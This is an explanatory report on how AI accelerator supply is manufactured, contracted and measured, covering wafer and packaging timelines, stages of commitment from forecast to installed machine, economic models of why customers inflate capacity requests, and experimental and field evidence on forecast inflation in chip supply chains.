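# Verifying semiconductor capacity allocations and measuring AI hardware supply

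## How an AI chip is ordered and made

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic involved in training and running AI models. Nvidia is the largest seller, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design them. None of these four companies owns a factory that can make accelerators, so they buy manufacturing from a handful of suppliers, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea. When those suppliers can't meet all the demand, they decide how much capacity each customer gets, which is called an allocation. People who forecast how much computing power AI companies will have follow allocations closely, because this year's contracts and production lines are evidence of next year's chip supply. That evidence is easy to misread without some idea of how a chip is made and how many commitments come before it.

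The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors Brochure* (2018) calls firms that only design chips "fabless" and firms that only manufacture them "foundries". TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest foundry and sells no products under its own name. It says in its annual report for 2025 that it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, so AI accelerators compete for factory space with phone processors, car electronics and many other products.

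### From wafer to data center

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. In several hundred steps, the foundry builds dozens of identical logic dies, the pieces that will do the calculating, on each wafer. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says that making a chip of any kind takes 12 weeks to more than six months, including four to eight weeks for final assembly and test. That leaves roughly two to five months for the wafer itself. Leading-edge logic probably falls toward the upper end, since more complex processes take longer.

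Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, meanwhile produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die. An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in the older H100. TSMC joins the memory and logic in a packaging process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It places the dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that connects them, and mounts the assembly on a base. TSMC cannot begin packaging until the memory arrives.

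The best public timings for these later steps come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much of the world's chip supply each AI designer uses. Epoch assumes that the foundry finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold (plausibly 8 to 14) and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale (plausibly 6 to 10).

| Step | Who does it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
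| Making the logic wafer | Foundry | Very roughly 2 to 5 months |
| Making HBM | Memory makers | Runs in parallel; the memory enters the package about 8 weeks before sale |
| Testing the wafer and cutting out the dies | Foundry or a test company | 1 to 4 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | TSMC and partners | About 8 weeks |
| Building servers and racks | Server makers | Probably weeks, if every part is at hand |
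| Installation | Cloud company or AI lab | Probably weeks in a finished building, years if there is none |

Together, these figures mean that an accelerator sold in December most likely entered the factory as a blank wafer between May and August. The figures are rough, and they can differ even within one organisation. In a shorter analysis of supply in 2025, Epoch AI dates the making of the logic die to 16 weeks before shipment, while its methodology uses 10 weeks. The 10 weeks are counted from the day the wafer is complete, which may explain much of the gap, since a wafer spends months in the factory. Treating the two figures as interchangeable would misdate a batch of wafers by about half a quarter.

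The last two rows of the table depend on things that chip factories do not control. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) describes securing land, power and buildings as a complex process that takes several years. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed lease payments for an OpenAI campus of about 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. It expects the first of nine construction phases to be complete in its fiscal year 2029, roughly calendar 2028. Making the chips for that site will take much less time than preparing the site.

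### Capacity, utilisation, yield and output

Descriptions of how much a factory makes can refer to four different quantities. Installed capacity is the most a line could process in a period. Utilisation is the fraction of that capacity in use. Yield is the fraction of units entering a step that come out working, and output is the number of working units the factory produces.

TSMC publishes enough to show the first gap for the company as a whole. Its annual report puts 2025 capacity at more than 17 million wafers, counting smaller wafers as fractions of a 300 mm one. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 15.022 million for the same year, or at most 88% of capacity. This ratio only approximates utilisation, because wafers shipped in January entered the factory the year before. The total also combines decades-old processes with the newest, so the lines that make AI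 chips may well have been full while others were partly idle.

Epoch AI gives 50 to 85% as the usual yield range for logic dies on advanced processes. Larger dies have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a flaw. Packaging yield is much higher, at above 98% in May 2026 according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. A packaging failure is still expensive, because it destroys a logic die that had already passed its tests and the memory attached to it.

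Suppose a packaging line has an installed capacity of 10,000 wafers a month and each wafer holds 16 accelerators, for a maximum of 160,000 accelerators a month. If the line runs at 90% of capacity and 98% of the packages work, it produces about 141,000. CoWoS and logic capacity are both measured in wafers per month, but a CoWoS wafer carries interposers and finished packages, while a logic wafer carries bare dies. A report that a customer has "secured 100,000 wafers" therefore means little unless it is clear which kind of wafer it refers to.

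A factory's production rate is also separate from its cycle time, which EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, defines as how long one product takes to pass through a process from start to finish. A factory that starts 60,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of three months has about 180,000 unfinished wafers inside it. A new line can therefore reach its full rate of wafer starts months before it delivers its first month's worth of chips.

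### Year-end rates and annual totals

Analysts usually quote packaging capacity as a monthly rate at the end of a year. For a growing line, multiplying that rate by 12 overstates how many wafers the line can process in the year. For example, a line that grows steadily from 60,000 wafers a month at the start of the year to 120,000 at the end averages 90,000 a month, so it can process 1.08 million wafers in the year. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 gives 1.44 million, which is a third too high.

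The monthly rates at the start and end of the year are not enough to calculate the year's total, which also depends on when the rate changed. If the line ran at 60,000 a month for eleven months and doubled in December, the total would be 780,000. If it doubled in February and stayed at that rate, the total would be 1.38 million. The earlier calculation assumed a steady increase, and outsiders rarely know whether that is true.

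Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve also overstates supply in the real figures for CoWoS. Epoch AI's analysis of 2025 puts year-end capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, up from 35,000 to 40,000 a year earlier. Twelve months at the later rate would be 780,000 to 900,000 wafers. Epoch instead assumes that capacity grew linearly between the two year-ends, and shifts the period back eight weeks to cover the months when chips sold in 2025 were being packaged. This gives about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The midpoint of the first estimate is about 40% higher than the midpoint of Epoch's. The year-end rate is useful as the starting point for estimating the next year's output.

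### The stages of commitment

Customers and suppliers start exchanging numbers long before any wafer enters production. The numbers range from what a customer hopes to buy to the machines that are up and running, and the table lists them in their usual order.

| Stage | Who knows the number | Who can still cancel | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | The customer and each supplier it tells | The customer, normally at no cost | The forecast itself, which proves only what the customer said |
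| Letter of intent | The signatories, and the public if they announce it | Normally either side | The signed letter |
| Capacity reservation or long-term agreement | The signatories; sums may reach company accounts | The customer, often by losing a deposit or paying anyway | The contract, a deposit, a reported purchase commitment |
| Binding purchase order | Buyer and supplier | The buyer, on whatever terms the contract sets | The order and the supplier's acceptance |
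| Wafer start | The foundry, and the customer it informs | The customer can halt work but normally pays for what is done | Factory records |
| Finished, tested chip | The packaging company and the designer | Nobody can undo production, though a sale may still fall through | Test records, stock counts |
| Shipment | Seller, buyer and carrier | The buyer, by rejecting or returning goods | Delivery and customs records |
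| Revenue | The seller; the public sees totals | Nobody, apart from returns and corrections | Company accounts |
| Installed machine | The data center's operator | The operator can switch it off or resell it | Inspection, operating records, power use |

The stages can overlap. Nvidia's filing describes agreements that let suppliers buy materials based on its criteria before it places firm orders. Supplying an AI lab can also involve several contracts. The lab may rent machines from a cloud company, which buys servers from a manufacturer, which buys accelerators from Nvidia, which buys wafers from TSMC. A firm order under one contract may be backed by only a forecast under the next, and news reports about "orders" often don't specify which contract is involved.

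The early stages produce the largest and least reliable numbers. Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, reported in early 2026 that cloud companies were sending TSMC "strong signals" and asking it directly for capacity. This is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't show volume. A percentage can be just as unreliable. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that it could supply only about 70% of what customers wanted, according to *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026). That figure depends on how much customers say they want, and buyers in a shortage have reasons to overstate it.

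Signed documents are somewhat firmer. Nvidia mentions in its filing memoranda of understanding with large investors, meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and warns that they may never become definitive agreements. The memoranda concern finance, but a letter of intent for chips has the same weakness.

Reservations are harder to classify. The same filing reports $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. It says Nvidia can in some cases cancel, reschedule or adjust these agreements before placing firm orders, possibly at a cost, but also that Nvidia may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand disappoints. These statements may apply to different contracts, which the total does not separate. By November the figure had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue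 hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Dividing that figure by the quarter's revenue does not show how many quarters of sales Nvidia has secured, because the commitments are costs spread over several years, while the revenue is three months of sales at prices that include a large profit.

Once wafers are in production, the main uncertainty is when the chips will be ready and who will receive them. Nvidia's earnings release of 26 August 2026 described Vera Rubin, its newest system, as "now in full production". The company's filing of the same day dates the first production shipments to the quarter that had begun a month earlier, so the results just published included none. Both statements were accurate, but a reader who took "full production" to mean that customers already had the chips would have dated the first deliveries a quarter too early.

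Finished chips can also sit unsold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese buyers. Making these unsold chips had already used wafers, memory and packaging. The US government later licensed small sales to China, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases. In the first half of its fiscal year 2027, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase obligations.

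Revenue is the first figure in this process that outsiders can get regularly and rely on. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion from data center products in the quarter to October 2026. Outsiders can tell from this that Nvidia made sales, but not where the machines are or whether they are switched on. In the previous quarter, customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in total revenue. Many of these customers are presumably server makers building for someone else, and Nvidia cautions in its filing that the end customer may be elsewhere. Nvidia also says that a lack of data center space may lead customers to delay buying new systems.

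### One order, four volumes

Honest reports of the same deal can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a chip designer tells its packaging supplier in January that it expects to need capacity for 1,000,000 accelerators that year. In March, after bargaining, it pays a deposit to reserve capacity for 700,000. By June it has placed binding orders for 500,000. By the end of December it has shipped 380,000, another 80,000 are still in packaging or test, and 40,000 are finished and waiting in a warehouse for server parts.

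A journalist could have accurately reported in January that the designer was planning for a million chips, in March that it had secured 700,000, in June that it had ordered 500,000, and in December that it had delivered 380,000. The figures also refer to different dates. The 120,000 accelerators ordered but not delivered by December may well ship by February, so the June report was early rather than optimistic. A forecaster who compared the January figure for this designer with the December figure for a rival would find a gap that might not exist. A forecaster who mistook the four reports for four separate deals would count 2.58 million accelerators, when only 420,000 exist so far.

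## Why customers ask for more capacity than they need

A chip designer that forecasts a need for 1,000,000 accelerators and later orders 500,000 may have misjudged its market, or it may have asked for more than it expected to need. Operations researchers have modelled inflated requests since the 1990s, mostly with shops that order from a manufacturer, but the models apply to any supplier that has to ration. In a shortage, a customer can exaggerate its needs to get a bigger share of existing capacity. Even a customer with no rivals can gain by exaggerating if its forecast persuades the supplier to build more.

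### The rationing game

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed how customers compete for scarce output, which they call the rationing game. They wanted to explain the "bullwhip effect", in which orders to a supplier vary more than the buyer's own sales, and the variation grows with each step away from the final buyer.

In the model, a manufacturer supplies several identical customers. Each customer knows how likely each level of demand is, but must order before anyone knows the actual demand or the factory's output. If orders exceed output, the manufacturer divides the output in proportion to the orders. A customer loses p on each unit it is short and h on each unit left over.

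With unlimited supply, the customer would order enough to cover its demand with probability p/(p + h), where p is the cost of a missing unit and h is the cost of a surplus unit. If a missing unit costs 40 and a surplus unit costs 10, the customer covers its demand 40/50, or 80%, of the time. We call this its honest order. When the factory's output is uncertain, the customer has a reason to order more. If the factory makes enough, adding one unit to the honest order makes no difference on balance, because the honest order already weighs the two costs against each other. If the factory falls short, a larger order gets the customer more units. Lee and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, where each customer's order is the best reply to everyone else's, all customers order more than the honest amount.

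In this model, customers limit their orders only because the factory might have enough capacity to fill them, and they would then have to take everything they asked for. If they can cancel or return the surplus for free, h is zero and they have no reason to limit their orders. The same is true when everybody knows that supply is far too small, since nobody then expects to receive a full order. Both conditions probably hold when customers submit non-binding demand forecasts during a severe shortage of AI chips.

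Customers play the rationing game only when they expect a shortage, so the gap between orders and needs is widest in a boom. The paper concludes that order data then have "little or even negative informational value" for a supplier planning its capacity. For example, Nvidia estimated that it could supply about 70% of demand. If its customers had asked for 25% more than they needed, that supply would have met about 87.5% of their real needs.

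### Allocation rules

How much a customer gains from exaggerating its order depends on how the supplier divides its capacity. If a supplier divides 100 units in proportion to orders, and customers A and B each order the 80 they need, each gets 50. If A orders 160 and B still orders 80, A gets about 67 and B about 33. B can restore the even split by ordering 160 too, but orders then total 320 units, or 3.2 times capacity, while the customers need only 160, or 1.6 times capacity.

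To receive its full 80 units, a customer has to place 80% of all orders, or four times as much as its rival. A would answer B's 160 with 640, and B would answer that with 2,560. Whatever the two orders are, at least one customer would want to order more. The same thing happens with any two customers whose combined needs exceed the capacity, as long as there is no penalty for exaggerating. Lariviere and Cachon, in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (1999), found more generally that there may be no equilibrium under proportional allocation, in which case a customer can justify any order above its real need. A supplier can stop the escalation by capping orders at, say, 100 units, but both customers would then order 100, and the supplier would still not learn what they need.

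They found the same problem with linear allocation, which subtracts an equal part of the shortfall from every order. Under uniform allocation, the supplier offers every customer an equal share. A customer that wants less than its share gets its whole order, and the supplier divides the remaining capacity equally among the others.

| Rule | Both order 80 | A orders 160, B orders 80 |
|---|---|---|
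| Proportional | 50 each | A gets 67, B gets 33 |
| Linear | 50 each | A gets 90, B gets 10 |
| Uniform | 50 each | 50 each |

Under the uniform rule, A gains nothing by ordering 160 and risks receiving too much. If B needed only 10, A would receive 90 units when it wanted 80. Ordering too little doesn't help either, because the supplier never gives a customer more than it ordered. Lariviere and Cachon show that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which customers order the amounts they want.

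Suppliers have reasons to avoid allocation rules that encourage truthful orders. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) finds that many rules invite exaggeration while others make customers order exactly what they need, but that the truthful rules can lower profits for the supplier and its customers. An equal split, for example, ignores how much each customer would earn from the capacity. It would also treat Nvidia and a small start-up alike, which a foundry is unlikely to want. Outsiders don't know what rules TSMC and the memory makers follow, and the decisions may well rest more on judgment than on a formula. But customers can benefit from exaggerating under any method, formal or not, in which a larger request tends to bring a larger allocation.

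### Double ordering

A customer can also inflate demand without exaggerating the size of any order. In double ordering, it places the same order with two or more suppliers, planning to keep whichever arrives first and cancel the rest. Adding up the orders then counts the same need more than once.

This can happen at several layers of the AI supply chain. An AI lab that needs 100 servers might ask two cloud companies for 100 each. If each cloud company fears a shortage and adds 20%, the chip designer sees demand for 240. If the designer adds another 20% when it asks the foundry for capacity, the foundry sees demand equivalent to 288 servers, nearly three times what the lab needs. Lee and colleagues describe the same build-up in a chain of retailers, wholesalers and a manufacturer, where each layer plays the rationing game against its own supplier. Once one cloud company delivers, the lab cancels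 its order with the other, and the apparent demand can disappear much faster than it grew.

### Making a forecast believable

Even a customer with no rivals benefits from extra capacity that somebody else pays for. *Contracting to Assure Supply* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2001) studies a manufacturer that buys a critical component from the only supplier able to make it. The manufacturer knows more than the supplier about how well its new product is likely to sell. It gives the supplier a forecast and offers a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the manufacturer places its final order once it knows more about demand.

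The supplier can believe a low forecast, because a manufacturer expecting high sales has no reason to hide them. It has reason to doubt a high forecast, because a manufacturer expecting low sales would also like the extra capacity. Cachon (2003), who restates the model in the review chapter *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts*, adds that the supplier can't easily detect a lie afterwards, because sales sometimes fall short even when the forecast was honest. A sophisticated supplier therefore ignores the forecast and looks at the contract the manufacturer offers.

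A supplier can learn whether a customer expects high demand by offering a contract that only such a customer would sign. Suppose the supplier can reserve an extra 60 units, and the customer would earn 100 on each if it needed them. A customer with strong prospects has an 80% chance of needing them, so the reservation is worth 4,800 to it (60 × 100 × 0.8). A customer with weak prospects has a 20% chance, so the reservation is worth 1,200 to it. If the supplier charges 3,000, only the customer with strong prospects will pay, so the supplier learns which kind of customer it has. If it charges 1,000, both kinds will pay and the supplier learns nothing.

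*Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) describes two contracts that discourage customers from inflating their forecasts. One charges a reservation fee that isn't proportional to the capacity reserved, so the supplier can offer a menu of amounts and fees and learn about the customer's forecast from its choice. The other induces the customer to place a firm order before the supplier secures capacity. A customer that doubts its own forecast will hesitate to pay the fee or order early.

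A supplier can also limit how much a customer may cut its forecast. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in the computer industry that requires a first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later, the customer may change the figure by up to 30%. After another four weeks, it may change the revised figure by up to 15%, and the result becomes a binding order. A first forecast of 100 therefore commits the customer to at least 59.5 units (100 × 0.7 × 0.85). A customer that needs 80 can still exaggerate, but a first forecast above about 134 would force it to buy more than it needs. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* analyses a similar arrangement, in which the customer's minimum order depends on its forecast and on how much the supplier has promised to make.

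Some contracts in the chip industry don't state a volume. *Horizontal Capacity Coordination for Risk Management and Flexibility* describes the two types of contract most often used when companies with their own factories send some of their production to foundries. The company either pays a fee in advance to reserve capacity or promises the foundry a fixed fraction of whatever demand turns out to be. Someone who learned that a foundry had been promised 30% of a product's output would still need a forecast of demand to estimate the number of wafers.

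### How much a customer reserves

A capacity reservation with a fee is better evidence than a forecast, but the customer still usually reserves more than it expects to use. The amount it reserves follows from a calculation based on a contract in Cachon's chapter. The customer pays a non-refundable fee r for each unit it reserves. Once it knows its demand, it pays a further price for each unit it takes and earns a margin m on that unit, after this price but before the fee.

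Consider the last unit the customer reserves. It costs r whatever happens, and it earns m only if demand is high enough for the customer to use it. If R is the total reserved, the expected gain from that last unit is m multiplied by the probability that demand exceeds R. The customer keeps reserving as long as this is more than r, and stops where

P(demand exceeds R) = r/m.

With a margin of 100 and a fee of 5, the customer requests capacity up to the 95th percentile of its demand forecast, where the chance of needing more is 5%. With a fee of 50, it requests capacity up to the median. The table applies this rule to a customer that considers every level of demand between 50,000 and 150,000 units equally likely, so its average expected demand is 100,000.

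| Fee per unit (margin 100) | Units reserved | Purchases expected | Reserved compared with expected purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 145,000 | 99,900 | 45% higher |
| 20 | 130,000 | 98,000 | 33% higher |
| 50 | 100,000 | 87,500 | 14% higher |
| 80 | 70,000 | 68,000 | 3% higher |

The customer in this table reserves more than twice as much in the first row as in the last, although its forecast is the same in every row and it isn't deceiving anybody. A cheap reservation works like insurance against unexpectedly high demand, so anyone who reads it as a sales forecast will overestimate sales. To infer the customer's forecast from its reservation, outsiders need to know the fee, the margin and how uncertain the customer is, and they usually don't know all three. For example, the customer in the table would reserve 130,000 at a fee of 20, but so would one that expects to need 124,000 and is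 sure its demand will be between 114,000 and 134,000.

The calculation changes if the customer pays a reservation fee only for units it doesn't use, under a contract that Erkoc and Wu studied and Cachon describes. If m is now the margin at the full price and f is the fee for an unused unit, the probability that demand exceeds the reservation becomes f/(m + f). With a fee of 50 and a margin of 100, the customer reserves at the 67th percentile of demand instead of the median. A deposit that the supplier deducts from the final bill has the same effect, because the customer loses it only on units it doesn't take. This matters for chips because designers such as Nvidia prepay some of their suppliers.

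Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the full price of any unit it leaves unused. How strongly this discourages over-ordering depends on how that price compares with the profit at stake. If packaging an accelerator costs 10 and the designer earns 90 on the finished product after paying for packaging, the formula gives 10/(90 + 10), or 10%, so the designer reserves packaging at the 90th percentile of its demand. With margins as large as those on AI accelerators, even a take-or-pay contract can cover many more units than the customer expects to sell. A forecaster therefore can't assume that all the contracted units will become chips, even though the supplier will be paid for them.

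A reservation also doesn't prove that the capacity exists. Customers often can't check what a supplier has built, and Cachon shows that a supplier may gain by building less than it has sold. Suppose it earns 40 on each unit it delivers, excluding the reservation fee, and spends 20 on each unit of capacity. It keeps the fee either way, so the fee doesn't affect how much it builds. If it shares the customer's view of demand, it builds until the chance of using another unit falls to 20/40, which happens at median demand. The customer in the first row of the table would have paid to reserve 145,000 units when only 100,000 existed, and it would find out only if demand rose above 100,000. Cachon considers this an extreme case, because real suppliers worry about courts and reputation. Erkoc and Wu found that a large enough penalty for undelivered capacity makes the supplier build what it promised.

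### Resale, reputation and rivalry

The reservation rule assumes that the customer buys once, cares only about its average profit, knows its margin and can't resell what it doesn't use. Relaxing these assumptions can raise or lower the amount it reserves. If the customer could resell unused capacity for 10 a unit, it would expect to lose less on each extra unit, and at a fee of 20 it would reserve about 139,000 units instead of 130,000. A customer that feared its margin would fall from 100 to 40 before delivery, perhaps because a better chip was coming, would reserve only 100,000. A shortage of cash would also reduce reservations.

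Chip designers and foundries deal with each other for many years, so a customer that exaggerates today may lose capacity later. Suppose exaggeration wins a customer 17 extra units, as it did for A under proportional allocation, but the supplier notices and cuts the customer's allocation by 5 units a year for five years. The customer loses 25 units, more than it gained by exaggerating. If it planned to leave the market in two years, it would lose only 10 and still come out ahead.

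*Simple Relational Contracts to Motivate Capacity Investment* (Taylor and Plambeck, 2007) describes how a customer's reputation affects the way semiconductor equipment makers treat its forecasts. Customers share non-binding forecasts, called "soft orders", to guide production. A supplier tends to start work on a soft order if the customer usually buys what it forecast or pays compensation when it cancels, but tends to wait for a firm order if the customer cancels without paying. Identical forecasts can therefore deserve very different weight depending on each customer's record.

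Reputation doesn't remove the problem completely. Taylor and Plambeck summarise a model by Ren and colleagues in which the supplier stops cooperating for a while whenever a customer forecasts high demand and demand turns out low. Customers that care enough about future business then forecast honestly. But demand sometimes turns out low even after an honest forecast, and the supplier has to punish that customer too, because otherwise a dishonest customer could always blame bad luck.

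A supplier might instead ignore forecasts and allocate by past purchases, as Lee and colleagues say General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard have done in shortages. This distorts orders in a different way. In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, Lariviere and Cachon (1999) studied "turn-and-earn" allocation, a version common in the car industry, and found that retailers increase their sales in slack periods to earn a larger allocation later. If a foundry followed a similar policy, a designer would buy extra wafers in a quiet year to get better access in the next shortage. Its purchases, though real, would overstate what it needed that year.

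Finally, a customer may value capacity because its rivals can't have it. Only a few companies buy the most advanced packaging in volume, so a unit reserved by one designer may be one its competitor goes without. If keeping a unit from a rival is worth g to the customer, whether or not the customer uses the unit, the probability in the reservation rule becomes (r − g)/m. With a fee of 20, a margin of 100 and g equal to 10, the customer in the table would reserve 140,000 units instead of 130,000, but its expected purchases would rise only from 98,000 to 99,500. If g were larger than the fee, the customer would reserve as much as the supplier would sell.

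## Experiments and order records on inflated demand

The models of rationing and forecast sharing assume that customers exaggerate whenever doing so is profitable. Researchers can test this in a laboratory because they know what each participant expected to sell. Company records show only what a customer forecast and later bought, but they reflect decisions with real money at stake. Both kinds of evidence show customers asking for more than they need, though laboratory participants were more honest than the models predict.

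### Forecasts in the laboratory

In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011), Özer, Zheng and Chen tested the case of a customer that has no rivals but wants its supplier to build more capacity. In each round, one participant played the customer, a manufacturer, and saw a private forecast of demand. The manufacturer reported a forecast to a second participant, the supplier, who then decided how much capacity to build. The report was free and non-binding, and the manufacturer placed its order after learning the actual demand.

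The experiment had four versions, which differed in the cost of capacity and the uncertainty of demand. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, repeated the version with the weakest original effect. The supplier paid 60 experimental dollars for each unit of capacity and sold each unit for 75, and the manufacturer resold it for 100. An unused unit therefore cost the supplier 60 and the manufacturer nothing. The private forecast ranged from 100 to 400 units, and actual demand could differ from it by up to 75 units.

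A supplier that cared only about profit, and expected the same of the manufacturer, would ignore the manufacturer's report. It would build about 159 units, the point at which the chance of using another unit falls to 60/75, or 80%. If it could see the private forecast, it would build 205 units for a forecast of 250.

Participants behaved differently. In the original experiment, reports rose by an average of 65 units for each 100-unit increase in the private forecast, and suppliers built 63 more units for each 100-unit increase in the report. Only eight people took part in this version, though they played 100 rounds. Leider and colleagues had 44 participants at Michigan and 46 at Cornell play 30 rounds each, and found similar results. Reports rose by 75 units at Michigan and 72 at Cornell for each 100 units of forecast, and capacity rose by 59 and 61 for each 100 units reported.

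The table applies the average relationships in the two repeat experiments to three forecasts.

| Private forecast | Report (Michigan, Cornell) | Capacity built (Michigan, Cornell) | Best capacity if the supplier knew the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 201, 216 | 168, 178 | 105 |
| 250 | 276, 287 | 212, 222 | 205 |
| 350 | 351, 359 | 256, 265 | 305 |

Manufacturers with weak prospects exaggerated most. Those with a private forecast of 150 inflated it by 34 to 44%, while those with a forecast of 350 inflated it by less than 3%. The experiment's design may explain part of this difference, since a manufacturer with a forecast near the maximum of 400 has little room to exaggerate believably. Because the inflation varied this much, no single discount would correct all the reports. Suppliers built too much capacity for manufacturers with low forecasts and too little for those with high ones.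 Capacity rose by about 44 units for every 100-unit increase in the private forecast, whereas the theory predicted no increase, and it would have risen by 100 if suppliers had known the true forecasts.

The honesty is surprising because the researchers matched participants anonymously and at random in every round, so nobody could earn a reputation. But being honest cost participants little money. In the repeat experiments, 3,300 experimental dollars were worth one real dollar, so the manufacturer earned less than a cent on each extra unit sold. A company that could lose a year of sales for lack of chips has a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

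Real buyers also deal with the same few suppliers for years, which could make them more honest than strangers in a laboratory. Özer, Zheng and Ren (2014), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, compared Chinese and American participants and found that the prospect of a long-term relationship sustained trust and honesty among the Chinese participants. Choi, Özer and Zheng (2016), in *Trust among Executives*, ran this kind of experiment with executives who had an average of 17 years' work experience, more than half of them in top management posts. But an executive in an experiment decides alone, while a large chip order passes through several departments that may want different things. The laboratory results are good evidence that a non-binding forecast can carry information, but they can't show how much Nvidia or Google inflates its forecasts.

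### Hoarding without a shortage

People sometimes order too much even when they have nothing to gain. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, studied this with the Beer Distribution Game, in which players run successive stages of a supply chain and order from one another. Their version gave players no good reason to hoard, because they had no rivals for the same supply, factories had no capacity limit, and final demand was constant. *When Less Leads to More* (Dogan and Sterman, 2005), an earlier analysis, reports that demand was four cases a week and that players knew this before they started.

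Even so, about 20% of the participants hoarded significantly. When deliveries faltered, they raised their target stock and ordered more, and they earned less as a result. In another summary of the results, Sterman and Dogan report that 22% placed orders more than 25 times the known demand, which would be over 100 cases a week.

One cause seems to be confusion about the delays in the game. The 2005 analysis found that participants typically did not understand them, so they could easily reorder goods already on their way. Another possible cause is that players build up stock in case others in the chain order badly, as *Order Stability in Supply Chains* suggests based on a similar experiment with constant demand.

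A chip designer employs planners who track outstanding orders, so the first mistake is less likely in the AI supply chain. The second cause is more plausible there, because one missing part holds up the whole accelerator, and a designer that doubts a supplier may want spare stock of that part. But the 20% is the share of players who hoarded significantly, so it can't be used to estimate how much of an order is excess.

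### Forecast orders for chip-making equipment

The best field evidence comes from one step further up the supply chain, where chip manufacturers buy the machines for their factories. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) tracks 3,031 orders that one of the largest chip manufacturers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average.

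The manufacturer placed non-binding soft orders for machines two years or more ahead, and usually made a firm order only three to six months before delivery. Until then it could change the delivery date or cancel. Industry observers put the cost of an hour's delay in installing capacity at more than $100,000, while an unnecessary soft order cost the manufacturer nothing directly. The manufacturer turned 53.2% of its soft orders into firm orders and cancelled the rest.

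To measure revision, Terwiesch and colleagues added up every change in an order's delivery date, in either direction. An order moved from May to March and then to June counted as five months of change (two plus three). The average order changed by 3.76 months. To measure cancellation, they divided the number of soft orders the manufacturer had cancelled with a supplier in the previous three months by its total number of orders. They estimated how both measures affected the time between firm order and delivery, controlling for the type and price of the machine, the delivery time requested and the state of the market.

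Suppliers delivered later to customers whose forecasts had been unreliable. Each month of changes to an order's date added about a quarter of a month to its delivery time. Cancellations added the most delay in booms, defined as periods when equipment makers' new orders exceeded their shipments. As the cancellation rate rose from zero to 45%, the estimated delay grew from 19.5 to 91.2 days in a boom, or about 1.6 days per percentage point, but only from 7.6 to 14.1 days in a slump. These figures are probably totals, although the article also describes them as the effect of each additional percentage point, which would add up to nearly seven years of delay in a boom.

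The manufacturer retaliated in turn by cancelling more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. The article says that a week of past lateness raised the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but this seems to be a misreading of the statistics. The estimate of 0.19 comes from a model of the odds of cancellation, with lateness measured in months. On that reading, a month of past lateness raises the odds by about 21%, which would take a typical order's chance of cancellation from 47% to about 52%.

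These results support the idea that reputation restrains exaggeration, but the restraint was incomplete, since the manufacturer still cancelled almost half of its soft orders. The manufacturer was also unusually powerful as the world's most important buyer of such equipment, and it bought each type of machine from only one supplier. Nvidia similarly has few alternatives to TSMC for advanced packaging. But TSMC has other customers waiting for its capacity, so it is probably harder to pressure than an equipment maker that depends on one large buyer.

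A smaller study, *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003), examined 143 soft orders, a type of forecast, from a major chip manufacturer to one of its largest equipment suppliers. The manufacturer cancelled 43 and bought 100, but it changed the delivery dates of 76 of those. Only 24, or 17% of the 143, went ahead without a change of date.

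The supplier had to decide when to start building each machine. If it started early, the customer might cancel or not yet want the machine, and if it waited, it might deliver late. Cohen and colleagues used the delivery records to estimate the costs that would explain its choices. The supplier behaved as if a month spent on a machine that the customer later cancelled cost about twice as much as a month's delay, and a month of storing a finished machine about three times as much. It therefore waited and largely ignored the forecasts. This was closer to the theory than the behavior of the laboratory participants, who built more when they received a higher report.

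Neither study can separate dishonest forecasts from honest ones that turned out wrong. For someone estimating future production, the motive matters less than how often forecasts become purchases.

### Cisco in 2001

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote down its inventory in 2001 in a well-known case of a company misled by its orders. In late 2000 it had so many orders that it was quoting delivery times of 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall*. Orders then fell suddenly and customers cancelled. Quarterly sales fell about 30%, from $6.7 billion to $4.73 billion, in the third quarter of fiscal 2001.

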